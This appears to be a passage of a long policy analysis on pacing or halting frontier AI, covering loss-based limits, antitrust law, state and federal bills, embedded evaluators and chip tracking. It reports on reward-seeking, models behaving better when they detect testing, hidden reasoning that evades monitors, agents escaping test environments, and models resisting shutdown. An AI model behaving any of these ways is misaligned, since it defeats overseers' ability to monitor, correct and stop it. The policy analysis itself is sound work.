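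The limits are measured in perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose it gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens that actually came next in a document. Their product is 1/16, and the square root of that is 1/4, the model's typical probability for the right token. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which is equivalent to choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

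Researchers usually quote loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.39 for a perplexity of 4 and 0.69 for a perplexity of 2. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the company's figures, measured on its own computer code. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
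| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began to make mathematical breakthroughs | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects the next major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Small differences in loss came with large differences in ability. Pachocki admits that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and he doesn't know what the next ones will be. This is the best argument for using loss as the measure. A ban on specific dangerous abilities works only if somebody thinks to test for them, while a limit on loss could stop a company before it reached abilities that nobody had foreseen. The company can also measure loss early, before the reinforcement learning that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

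OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be. If it were a loss of 0.70, the industry might be close to it. OpenAI's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased one has reached 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The unreleased model is almost halfway from 0.761 to 0.70.

### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December, Kaplan welcomed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's losses in return. Kaplan also raised three objections to using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses of four older OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

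| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026) also singles out the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

Pachocki had already acknowledged this weakness and proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". So the comparison rules out a limit based on loss alone, but OpenAI did not ask for one.

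Kaplan's second objection is harder to answer. A company could make its model's loss look worse without making the finished product worse, for example by changing how it ends the first stage of training. This would cost the company almost nothing, since customers don't pay for a low loss. By contrast, to score worse on a test of practical ability, it would have to make the product worse or lie.

That protection is weaker for models that a company keeps for its own research, because no customer would notice a poor score. Those may be the most worrying models, so Kaplan wants embedded evaluators to test unreleased models.

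The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to seek high scores by any means. Kaplan's evidence is that a measure of misbehaviour fell from 3.19 in the smallest of four recent Claude models to 2.67 in the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it is weak because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

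Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a general capability score, tests of whether models can evade their monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Both companies want several measures, so they are closer than their dispute over measures suggests. They could compare losses directly if they agreed on a test. Microsoft has already measured one of its models on OpenAI's data and reported 0.819, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The larger gaps are political. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify what safety milestone would lift the limit or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

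*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) instead proposes capping the compute that a company spends on making models more capable, which avoids having to measure intelligence. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research pass as something else. But auditors would have to classify a company's projects one by one, and the company would know far more about those projects than the auditors would.

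### Slowing down alone

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, responds to these appeals by saying that the companies are free to slow down now. He is right about any single company. OpenAI paused some of its work in September, and Anthropic has delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks, both without needing anyone's permission.

A company that slows down by itself can achieve little. If the leader is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops permanently, it delays the frontier by two months. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker notes that Google has launched four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. OpenAI complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other companies apply similar standards.

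A company can also lead by example, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI quickly followed Anthropic on evaluators, and Anthropic followed OpenAI in publishing its losses. But a company can copy these practices without falling behind, which is not true of a long delay.

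American companies could slow down much more if they did it together, even if China didn't join them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would therefore slow Chinese developers too, and reduce the American lead by less than people tend to assume.

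Washington may never feel far enough ahead to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people there how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Chinese models have trailed consistently for a year, but each new sign of Chinese strength revives the fear of losing, even when it has little to do with frontier AI. Amodei's wish for the largest possible lead has the same weakness, because it doesn't specify when the lead is big enough to slow down.

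### Investors

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest public share offering in history, gaining many new owners who expect growth. In its prospectus, it warned them that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. It added that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to thezvi.

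So far investors have hardly objected. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. The prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in October. If nothing else changes, postponing all of a company's future profits by six weeks lowers its value by only about 1%, assuming a required return of 10% a year. The main danger to shareholders is a delay long enough for customers to switch to a rival and stay.

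Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, company law lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit. Securities law can make the company more guarded about what it discloses. A "quiet period" follows a new offering, in Anthropic's case until 14 December, and shareholders can sue over misleading omissions from a prospectus. Thezvi expected these rules to keep Anthropic from publishing its losses before that date. Anthropic published them ten days before it, so the rules were evidently less of an obstacle than he feared.

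### Antitrust law

Companies are much less free to slow down together. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to restrict what they supply. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed to release no better models before next summer, their customers could sue for three times any losses the agreement caused them.

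A good motive might not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing test methods or security advice is easier to defend than a joint limit on training, because it need not reduce what anyone sells. A company can announce a limit and keep to it on its own. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that companies could adopt individually, which is legally safer but leaves each of them free to drop out. Competitors are also allowed to lobby together for a law that restricts them all.

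Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle by passing an exemption or setting the limit itself. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors when he finds a threat to national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Antitrust law is therefore a serious barrier only while the government is unwilling to help. Sacks's answer leaves out that, although each company may slow down by itself, the companies need the government's help to promise one another that they will.

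### Critics of company-led pacing

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but thinks his fears come second to his business, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf mainly objects that Amodei trusts the industry to police itself, under rules that suit Anthropic. Supervisors can work inside banks because the law puts them there and backs them with heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company invites would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. They would also earn far less than the company's employees working beside them, and would eventually apply for jobs there.

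Karpf wrote this in September, and the second essay addresses part of the complaint by proposing evaluators and testing backed by law. But Anthropic privately asked Congress for something weaker. Its draft bill, which Politico published in October, would have let the government stop a model only if it persuaded a judge that the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, and after protests Anthropic promised to revise that part. Karpf's advice to read the essays with the company's interests in mind looks sound.

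Tech Trenches also finds that each of Anthropic's warnings in 2026 came close to a product launch or a step towards the share offering, but concedes that this doesn't prove anyone planned the timing. The pattern is weak evidence, because Anthropic launched products so often that almost any date would have been close to one. The newsletter has a stronger point when it asks how an outsider could tell that the delay took place, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when the pause ends.

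Some critics in the industry fear the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan has no safeguard against bad officials. He also argues that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would let today's leaders keep newcomers out. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would exempt most start-ups but not one trying to catch up with the leaders.

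Others think pacing is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, wrote, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's plan but thinks that even the "top" that Anthropic is racing to is "woefully inadequate", and that the company is pulling others into a race to superintelligence. A 90-day wait ends even if nobody has learned to control the model.

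That objection applies to the speed limit more than to the fifth principle. If an agency could forbid a company from making further progress until it met a safety threshold, and no company knew how to meet it, development would pause for as long as the agency enforced the threshold. Amodei calls a pause infeasible, but he has proposed a law that could impose one on every frontier company in the United States.

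## Which partial measures are within reach, and what does each make possible later?

No American law yet gives officials a clear power to stop an AI company from training a model. But governments and companies have adopted or proposed many smaller measures that a later halt or controlled takeoff could build on. Each can provide information about what companies are building, legal authority to stop it, physical control over the chips, or trust between rivals. A halt would need all four. For example, a government would need information to know which companies to stop, and legal authority to do more than ask them.

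In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that safety advocates had mostly sought measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. He thought these had been all that seemed possible but were no longer enough. Each measure is still worth judging by what it would let a government do later that it otherwise couldn't.

### What the states make companies disclose

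Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

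California signed laws in October that create a process for validating auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). If a halt ever required hundreds of people who could read a company's training records, some might come from this new profession.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the boldest state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice had become law. Transparency requirements are therefore within reach partly because they demand little. A state legislature and governor can adopt them without the agreement of the federal government or China, and companies that already publish safety frameworks have little reason to oppose them.

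The state laws leave large gaps. Companies report incidents to state offices, so the White House may not hear of one in time to warn another country. None of the laws lets officials block a training run before it starts. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and according to Jared Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. A company that has trained one model above that threshold must still publish a framework, but the rules for individual models may miss many important models.

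Washington could also override the state laws. The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court, but it had filed no lawsuits by March, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026). Congress is the greater threat. A 269-page House draft from June would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In return, large developers would have had to send incident reports to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, which would have received $100 million a year for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that many of the draft's duties closely track the state laws. For a later halt, this could be a fair trade, because one federal office would have the information now split among several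 state offices, but it would be a bad one if the federal duties were weak and Congress never strengthened them.

The federal government already sees some models before release under Trump's voluntary order of June 2026, but it shares little of what it learns. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that confidentiality rules cover all the testing, and that David Sacks expected the testing to apply only to models with a big jump in hacking ability. The testing framework was also confidential, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Trump to publish it. Secret test results can alarm officials, as Mythos did, but officials can't use them to show voters or a foreign government why a halt is necessary.

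### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators see much more than a state office does. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited publishing rights, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

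OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator with this kind of access could help establish whether a company that announces a delay has really delayed anything, which outsiders cannot tell. A training run on tens of thousands of chips takes many engineers and leaves traces in schedules, budgets and internal messages. If rival companies promised each other to slow down, such evaluators could check the promise without handing one company's secrets to another.

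The companies invited the embedded evaluators in and could ask them to leave, although a sudden expulsion would be a warning sign. The companies' right to request delays in publication is harmless when it applies to a technical paper, but dangerous when the news is that a training run starts next week. A slowdown would also require evaluators to have the same access at Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers. Amodei wants American law to require embedded evaluators, which would at least make them harder to expel.

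### Who could stop a model?

The European Union has the broadest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026). A company with $50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

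The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or of knowing that it will, so the Commission may learn of a model before it is finished.

But the Commission's power applies to what companies sell in Europe. A company could train a model in Texas and use it only for its own research without losing any European customers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, over break-ins by their AI agents during tests. The investigations may show how far the Commission's power extends, because some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, Europe can act only after a company has released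 a dangerous model as a product.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), one of several competing proposals in the U.S. Congress, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use those controls. The company would have to obey while it appealed, and government inspectors could visit to check that it had complied.

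A serious incident could be a model resisting a shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. Unintended behaviour that killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage would also count. These thresholds are fairly low, but the incident must already have happened, and events during "structured testing" don't count. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the Hugging Face break-in was part of a test. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but a law inspired by loss of control shouldn't leave this open to argument.

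The bill's list of powers doesn't mention training, so a company would have a good case that officials could not forbid a new run. The bill also covers only systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices. At an assumed $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations at the chip speeds used earlier. The 60-day run on 20,000 chips described earlier would cost about $58 million, so the bill would not cover it unless officials also counted the experiments that led up to it. Disobeying an order could cost a company $20 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might prefer to pay, though the Attorney General could also ask a court to step in.

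The FRONTIER Act, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The article also reports that three senators, including Majority Leader John Thune, have drafted their own bill.

Anthropic's draft bill would give the government less power. Only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to suspend a model, and only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would forbid every other department and officer to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits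 and incident reports, which make up most of what the three states have achieved.

Several experts quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* objected that this could leave governments with less authority than they have now. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that state courts would lose their power to suspend a model, even to prevent an imminent catastrophe. The federal judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer but would not be instructed to weigh the harm to the public.

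Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged the draft less harshly. He called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, but better on auditors' access to information. He also understood why someone who takes safety seriously might limit a president's power to punish an AI company he dislikes. Anthropic had reason to worry, since the Pentagon banned it in February and the Commerce Department forced two of its models offline in June. But a law could guard against favouritism by requiring written reasons and fast judicial review, without making the emergency power so hard to use.

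Congress passed none of these bills before it left for the midterms, and any still pending when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Members have a few weeks left to attach one to a larger package. Government funding runs out on 11 December, and leaders also want to finish the annual defence bill, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). Sponsors of any bill that lapses will have to start again in a House that Democrats control, where a bill overriding state laws will be harder to pass.

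The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (meaning AI in general) gives officials no authority, but its promises now have deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the six companies are to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December 2026, and to announce by then how they will introduce internal controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for those controls are due, and an independent committee of each company's board should have met to review compliance.

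Trump called the Accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Accord sets no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, but unlike the Kill Switch Act, it covers both training and release. If the companies keep to the schedule, each will have staff, an auditor and directors responsible for safety by February. A later law could then give those people legal duties without having to create their jobs. The law would also have to settle what an auditor must tell the government.

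### Finding and tracking the chips

A registry would record who owns each advanced chip, where it is and which other chips it works with. No country is known to have a complete one. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report large training runs and computing clusters, and in 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. The department never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

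A government could begin by registering new chips, which are the easiest to track. If world computing capacity keeps tripling every year, a registry that starts in January 2027 and leaves out older chips would still cover about 89% of capacity by January 2029. Starting a year later would triple the unregistered stock, which is a strong reason to start before anyone has agreed to a halt.

A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply reaches a server in Singapore after 15 milliseconds, the request and reply together covered at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, which is closer than any part of mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network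 may have been busy.

Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, one of the May 2025 bills that would require location checks on chips, would also make exporters report chips found in the wrong place. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. On 3 December 2026, Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for the defence bill, according to The Washington Sun.

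The bill's main gap is that it doesn't require checks on chips that never leave the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. Lawmakers wrote it to catch smugglers, not to detect undeclared training runs inside the country. A location check also doesn't show what a chip is doing. Location checks could still help verify a treaty if both sides accepted them on chips in their own countries.

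The November rule on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad may produce a partial registry by accident. Data centres that apply for licences will have to tell the Commerce Department about their chips and customers. Congress could require large American data centres to report the same information. It would need either the support of cloud companies or enough votes to overcome their opposition. It would also need a way to protect the records from thieves and spies.

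### Promises that depend on others

Rival governments can build some trust by telling each other about accidents, which is the purpose of the planned US–China incident channel. But each government can share only what it knows. Under California's law, a company could wait two weeks before reporting that its agents had escaped, and a Chinese victim might find them first. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which one of the Kill Switch Act's sponsors introduced in June, would require developers to report safety incidents under federal law, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). A domestic rule requiring fast reporting would therefore make the channel more useful, and only Congress would have to agree to it.

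Rivals can also promise to slow down if others do, so that no company or country has to stop alone. In January, Demis Hassabis promised to support a pause if the others joined, but he named no companies and no limit, so nobody could tell when the promise should take effect.

Whether conditional pledges hold after one company refuses depends on how many partners each company requires. Suppose five companies each promise to stop large training runs if enough of the others do. Three require two partners, one requires three, and one requires all four. If all five sign, every condition is met. If the company that requires all four refuses, the others still have three partners each, which is enough. But if every company had required all four, a single refusal would have released everyone.

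A conditional promise can fail because its condition is vague, or because the condition is clear but goes unmet. Before 2020 the European Union offered to raise its target for cutting emissions from 20% to 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never judged their efforts comparable and stayed at 20%. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has a clear condition, since 44 named countries must ratify it, but several have not, including the United States and China, so it has never come into force. Both countries had nevertheless stopped test explosions by the end of 1996, which suggests that countries can begin parallel restraint before a treaty takes effect.

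A useful promise on AI would name the companies or countries that have to join, set a limit on training and say who verifies it. Embedded evaluators could check the companies' compliance. But companies that make such a promise together risk antitrust suits. Plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI, Crowell & Moring report. Governments don't face that obstacle. A US president could offer tomorrow to forgo training runs above a certain size if China did the same and admitted inspectors, but neither government has made such an offer.

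### A halt ordered in 2027

If a president decides after a new accident to stop American companies from training models above 10^25 operations, the president should freeze those runs at once and use the next 30 days to check compliance. If companies instead had 30 days to stop, the earlier assumptions about chip speed imply that one with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations, ten times the limit, before the deadline.

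The lawyers would then need to cite a legal power. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, surveyed the powers that might apply and concluded that full oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

| Existing power | What the president could do | Why it may not stop training |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners get controlled technology | American staff could continue the run |
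| Defense Production Act | Demand information and direct resources to national defence | Congress wrote it to increase production, and it expires unless renewed |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Impose economic sanctions in an emergency | It deals with threats from abroad |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Shut down electronic "devices" in an emergency | It is unclear whether these include data centres |
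| Federal contracts | Attach conditions to government business | A company can give up the business |

Export controls would be the quickest partial measure. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company announced on the day the June order arrived that it was disabling its two newest models, although the letter gave no details of the security concern. But that order did not cover training. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that the law is unsettled on whether using a model on an American server counts as an export. A similar order aimed at training would badly disrupt companies with many foreign researchers, while other companies could rearrange their teams.

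The Defense Production Act looks more promising because it covers industry inside the United States. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that Congress designed the Act's main powers for steel mills and tank factories, and that the latest extension ran only through September 2026. A president could use the Act in 2027 only if Congress had renewed it. Critics of Biden's reporting rule argued that the Act concerns production and cannot justify restrictions. Bullock and his co-authors considered this a weak argument against collecting information, but it would be stronger against an order to stop frontier AI development.

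A company could immediately challenge an AI halt in court, and if the president had ordered it without authorization from Congress, a judge might block it within a month. In April 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. A judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court ended the seizure in June because Congress had not given him that power.

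The president would also need to know who was training what. After Biden's order of October 2023, the Commerce Department took about three months to start collecting reports. Calling the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute would be faster. They know which customers have rented thousands of connected chips, though not always what those customers are running. Officials could probably find most of the very large American runs within days. A run just above 10^25 operations is harder to find, because 10,000 H100s could complete it in 29 days. A company could also divide a run between sites, or describe it as several experiments that each fell below the limit.

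Almost nobody would be available to carry out inspections. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI would know a good deal about those two companies, but they work for independent organisations under agreed terms, not for the government. Keeping two inspectors on duty at all hours takes about ten people per site, so 100 sites would need about 1,000. If CAISI dropped all its other work and spent the full $100 million a year that the House draft offered it on inspectors, it could employ about 400, at $250,000 each including overheads.

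Even a perfectly enforced US pause would leave Chinese developers free to continue. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind, so the United States would keep its lead through a pause of a month or two but might lose it in a pause of a year. Without an agreement with Beijing, a president would come under growing pressure to end the longer pause.

The order would still probably stop the biggest known runs within days, mostly because companies would agree to stop. The leading ones are few and visible, several of their chiefs have asked for a slower pace, and defying a president during an emergency is bad for business. OpenAI has already held back a full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The order would fail first against a company that sued, then against undeclared runs, and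 finally because of the fear of losing to China.

A different law would have helped more than a more severe emergency. Congress could require companies to give notice before every large training run and let an agency suspend a run for a fixed period, subject to court review within days. No measure now in force does both.

| Measure and status in December 2026 | Information | Legal authority | Physical control | Trust between rivals |
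|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws: California's in force, New York's and Illinois's from January 2027 | Safety frameworks, incident reports; audits from 2028 in Illinois | Fines for breaking disclosure rules | None | Little |
| Embedded evaluators: at Anthropic and OpenAI | Detailed, within agreed terms | None | None | Could confirm that a company kept a promise |
| White House Accord: voluntary, with deadlines to 31 January 2027 | Reports to company boards | None | None | Regular meetings on standards |
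| EU AI Act: powers in force since August 2026 | Notice of large models; official evaluations | Can restrict sales in Europe | None | Little |
| AI Kill Switch Act: not passed | Incident reports within 15 days | Can shut down a model after an incident | Off switches for models, not chips | None |
| Anthropic's draft bill: under revision | Outside evaluations and incident reports | Narrow, and removes some existing powers | None | None |
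| Chip registry: none for American data centres | Who owns which chips, and where | None by itself | Shows inspectors where to go | Gives rivals figures to compare |
| Location checks: optional software; bill not passed | Rough position of exported chips | None by itself | Helps to catch smuggling | Could reduce it if only one side controls the checks |
| US–China incident channel: agreed, details undecided | Warnings about accidents | None | None | Fewer false alarms |
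| Conditional promises: loose ones from companies, none from governments | None | None | None | High if someone can verify them |

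## Do partial measures lead to stronger ones?

A government with auditors, incident reports and a register of chips could carry out a halt more easily, but it might also see less need for one. People who favour small steps expect each law to produce officials, evidence and supporters for the next. Their critics expect a weak law to satisfy the public's demand for action, give the industry rules it can accept, and use up the little time available.

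The disagreement is about whether passing a weak law would raise the chance of a halt enough to justify seeking the law first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign demanding an immediate halt has a 5% chance of success. A campaign that seeks a weak law first has a 60% chance of getting it, but if it fails, the lost time cuts the chance of a halt to 3%. Seeking the weak law first then makes a halt more likely only if the chance of a halt after the law passes is above 6.3%. A law that raised the chance to 7% would be a good first step, but one that lowered it to 4% by reassuring people would be a mistake unless it did a lot of good by itself.

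Campaigns for partial measures and for stronger ones don't always compete, though. California's and New York's frontier AI laws did not compete with any stronger bill, so a group that wanted a ban lost almost nothing by endorsing them.

### How one law changes the politics of the next

Political scientists call it policy feedback when a law changes who has a stake in politics, and so which laws can pass later. The classic American example is Social Security, the state pension that Congress created in 1935. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Louise Campbell showed that the pension gave older people an income, free time and something in common to defend. They went from being less politically active than younger adults to being more active, which has made the pension very hard to cut.

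AI laws could create supporters too, but probably fewer. Compulsory audits would create jobs for people who understand the dangers and can explain them to politicians. But many of these auditors would lose their jobs in a shutdown, because there would be no new models to audit. A controlled takeoff would need more auditors, so they may come to favour it over a shutdown.

Companies can also learn that a rule costs less than they feared. When the United States banned most spray cans that used CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) in 1978, manufacturers switched to other propellants without much trouble. But a company learns this only about rules of the same kind, so an AI developer that finds it cheap to publish a safety framework doesn't learn how much it would cost to stop its training runs.

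There is fairly direct evidence that weak measures can reassure people too much. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six experiments in 2019 in which people became less willing to support a carbon tax once they could also choose a much milder policy, which signed households up for green electricity unless they opted out. Similarly, in the AI Policy Institute's survey, far fewer voters chose a temporary ban when the alternative was safety standards than when it was no regulation. In the carbon experiments, the milder policy no longer reduced support for the tax when the researchers played down the tax's cost and explained how little the milder policy would achieve, though people still liked the milder policy. Campaigners can therefore support a weak AI law with less risk of losing support for a stronger one if they are frank about how little the weak law does.

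A new agency may also suffer regulatory capture, because it relies on information from the companies it regulates and often hires their staff. A later halt could then be harder to achieve than if no agency existed, because companies could cite the agency's certificates as proof that their models were safe.

Finally, a weak national law can replace stronger local ones. In 1964 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered tobacco companies to put health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. Congress overrode the order the next year with a law that required a milder warning on packets and stopped the commission and the states from requiring any in advertisements until 1969. Tobacco companies later used the packet warning as a defence when sick smokers sued them.

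Congress treated car exhaust differently from cigarettes. In 1967 it overrode the states' exhaust standards but let California keep stricter ones, and ten years later it let other states adopt California's. For decades California's rules helped make national standards stricter, until Congress and President Trump blocked several of California's rules in 2025. The bills now in Congress that would override state AI laws are closer to the cigarette law.

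### Ozone, 1985 to 1990

The ozone treaties are the best historical case for small steps. At Vienna in March 1985, governments tried but failed to agree on binding limits. The United States and its allies wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans, which they had mostly given up already. The European Community preferred a cap on factory capacity, which its producers were well below. So the governments signed a framework without limits and a resolution asking the UN's environment agency to organise more talks and aim for a protocol in 1987.

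Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. The Montreal Protocol followed on schedule in September 1987 and required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica would have alarmed governments even without the Vienna framework. But because of the framework, they already had a date for talks and delegates who knew the subject, which probably saved a year or two.

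Substitutes explain much of what came next. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for alternatives around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. It started again in 1986 as the talks resumed, and said it could have substitutes on the market in about five years if there were enough demand. The treaty created that demand by cutting CFCs by half. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The limited measure had turned DuPont from an opponent of stronger measures into a supporter, because companies that had invested in substitutes now had a reason to want CFCs phased out.

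The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave other countries a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. In 1990 rich countries set up a fund to pay for the changes poorer members had to make. China and India, which had stayed out, then joined.

The protocol was also easy to tighten. For chemicals already on its list, a two-thirds majority of members could order faster cuts, provided those members accounted for at least half of total consumption. The decision bound all members, and no parliament had to ratify it. Scientists reviewed the evidence at least every four years, so members had a regular occasion to use this power.

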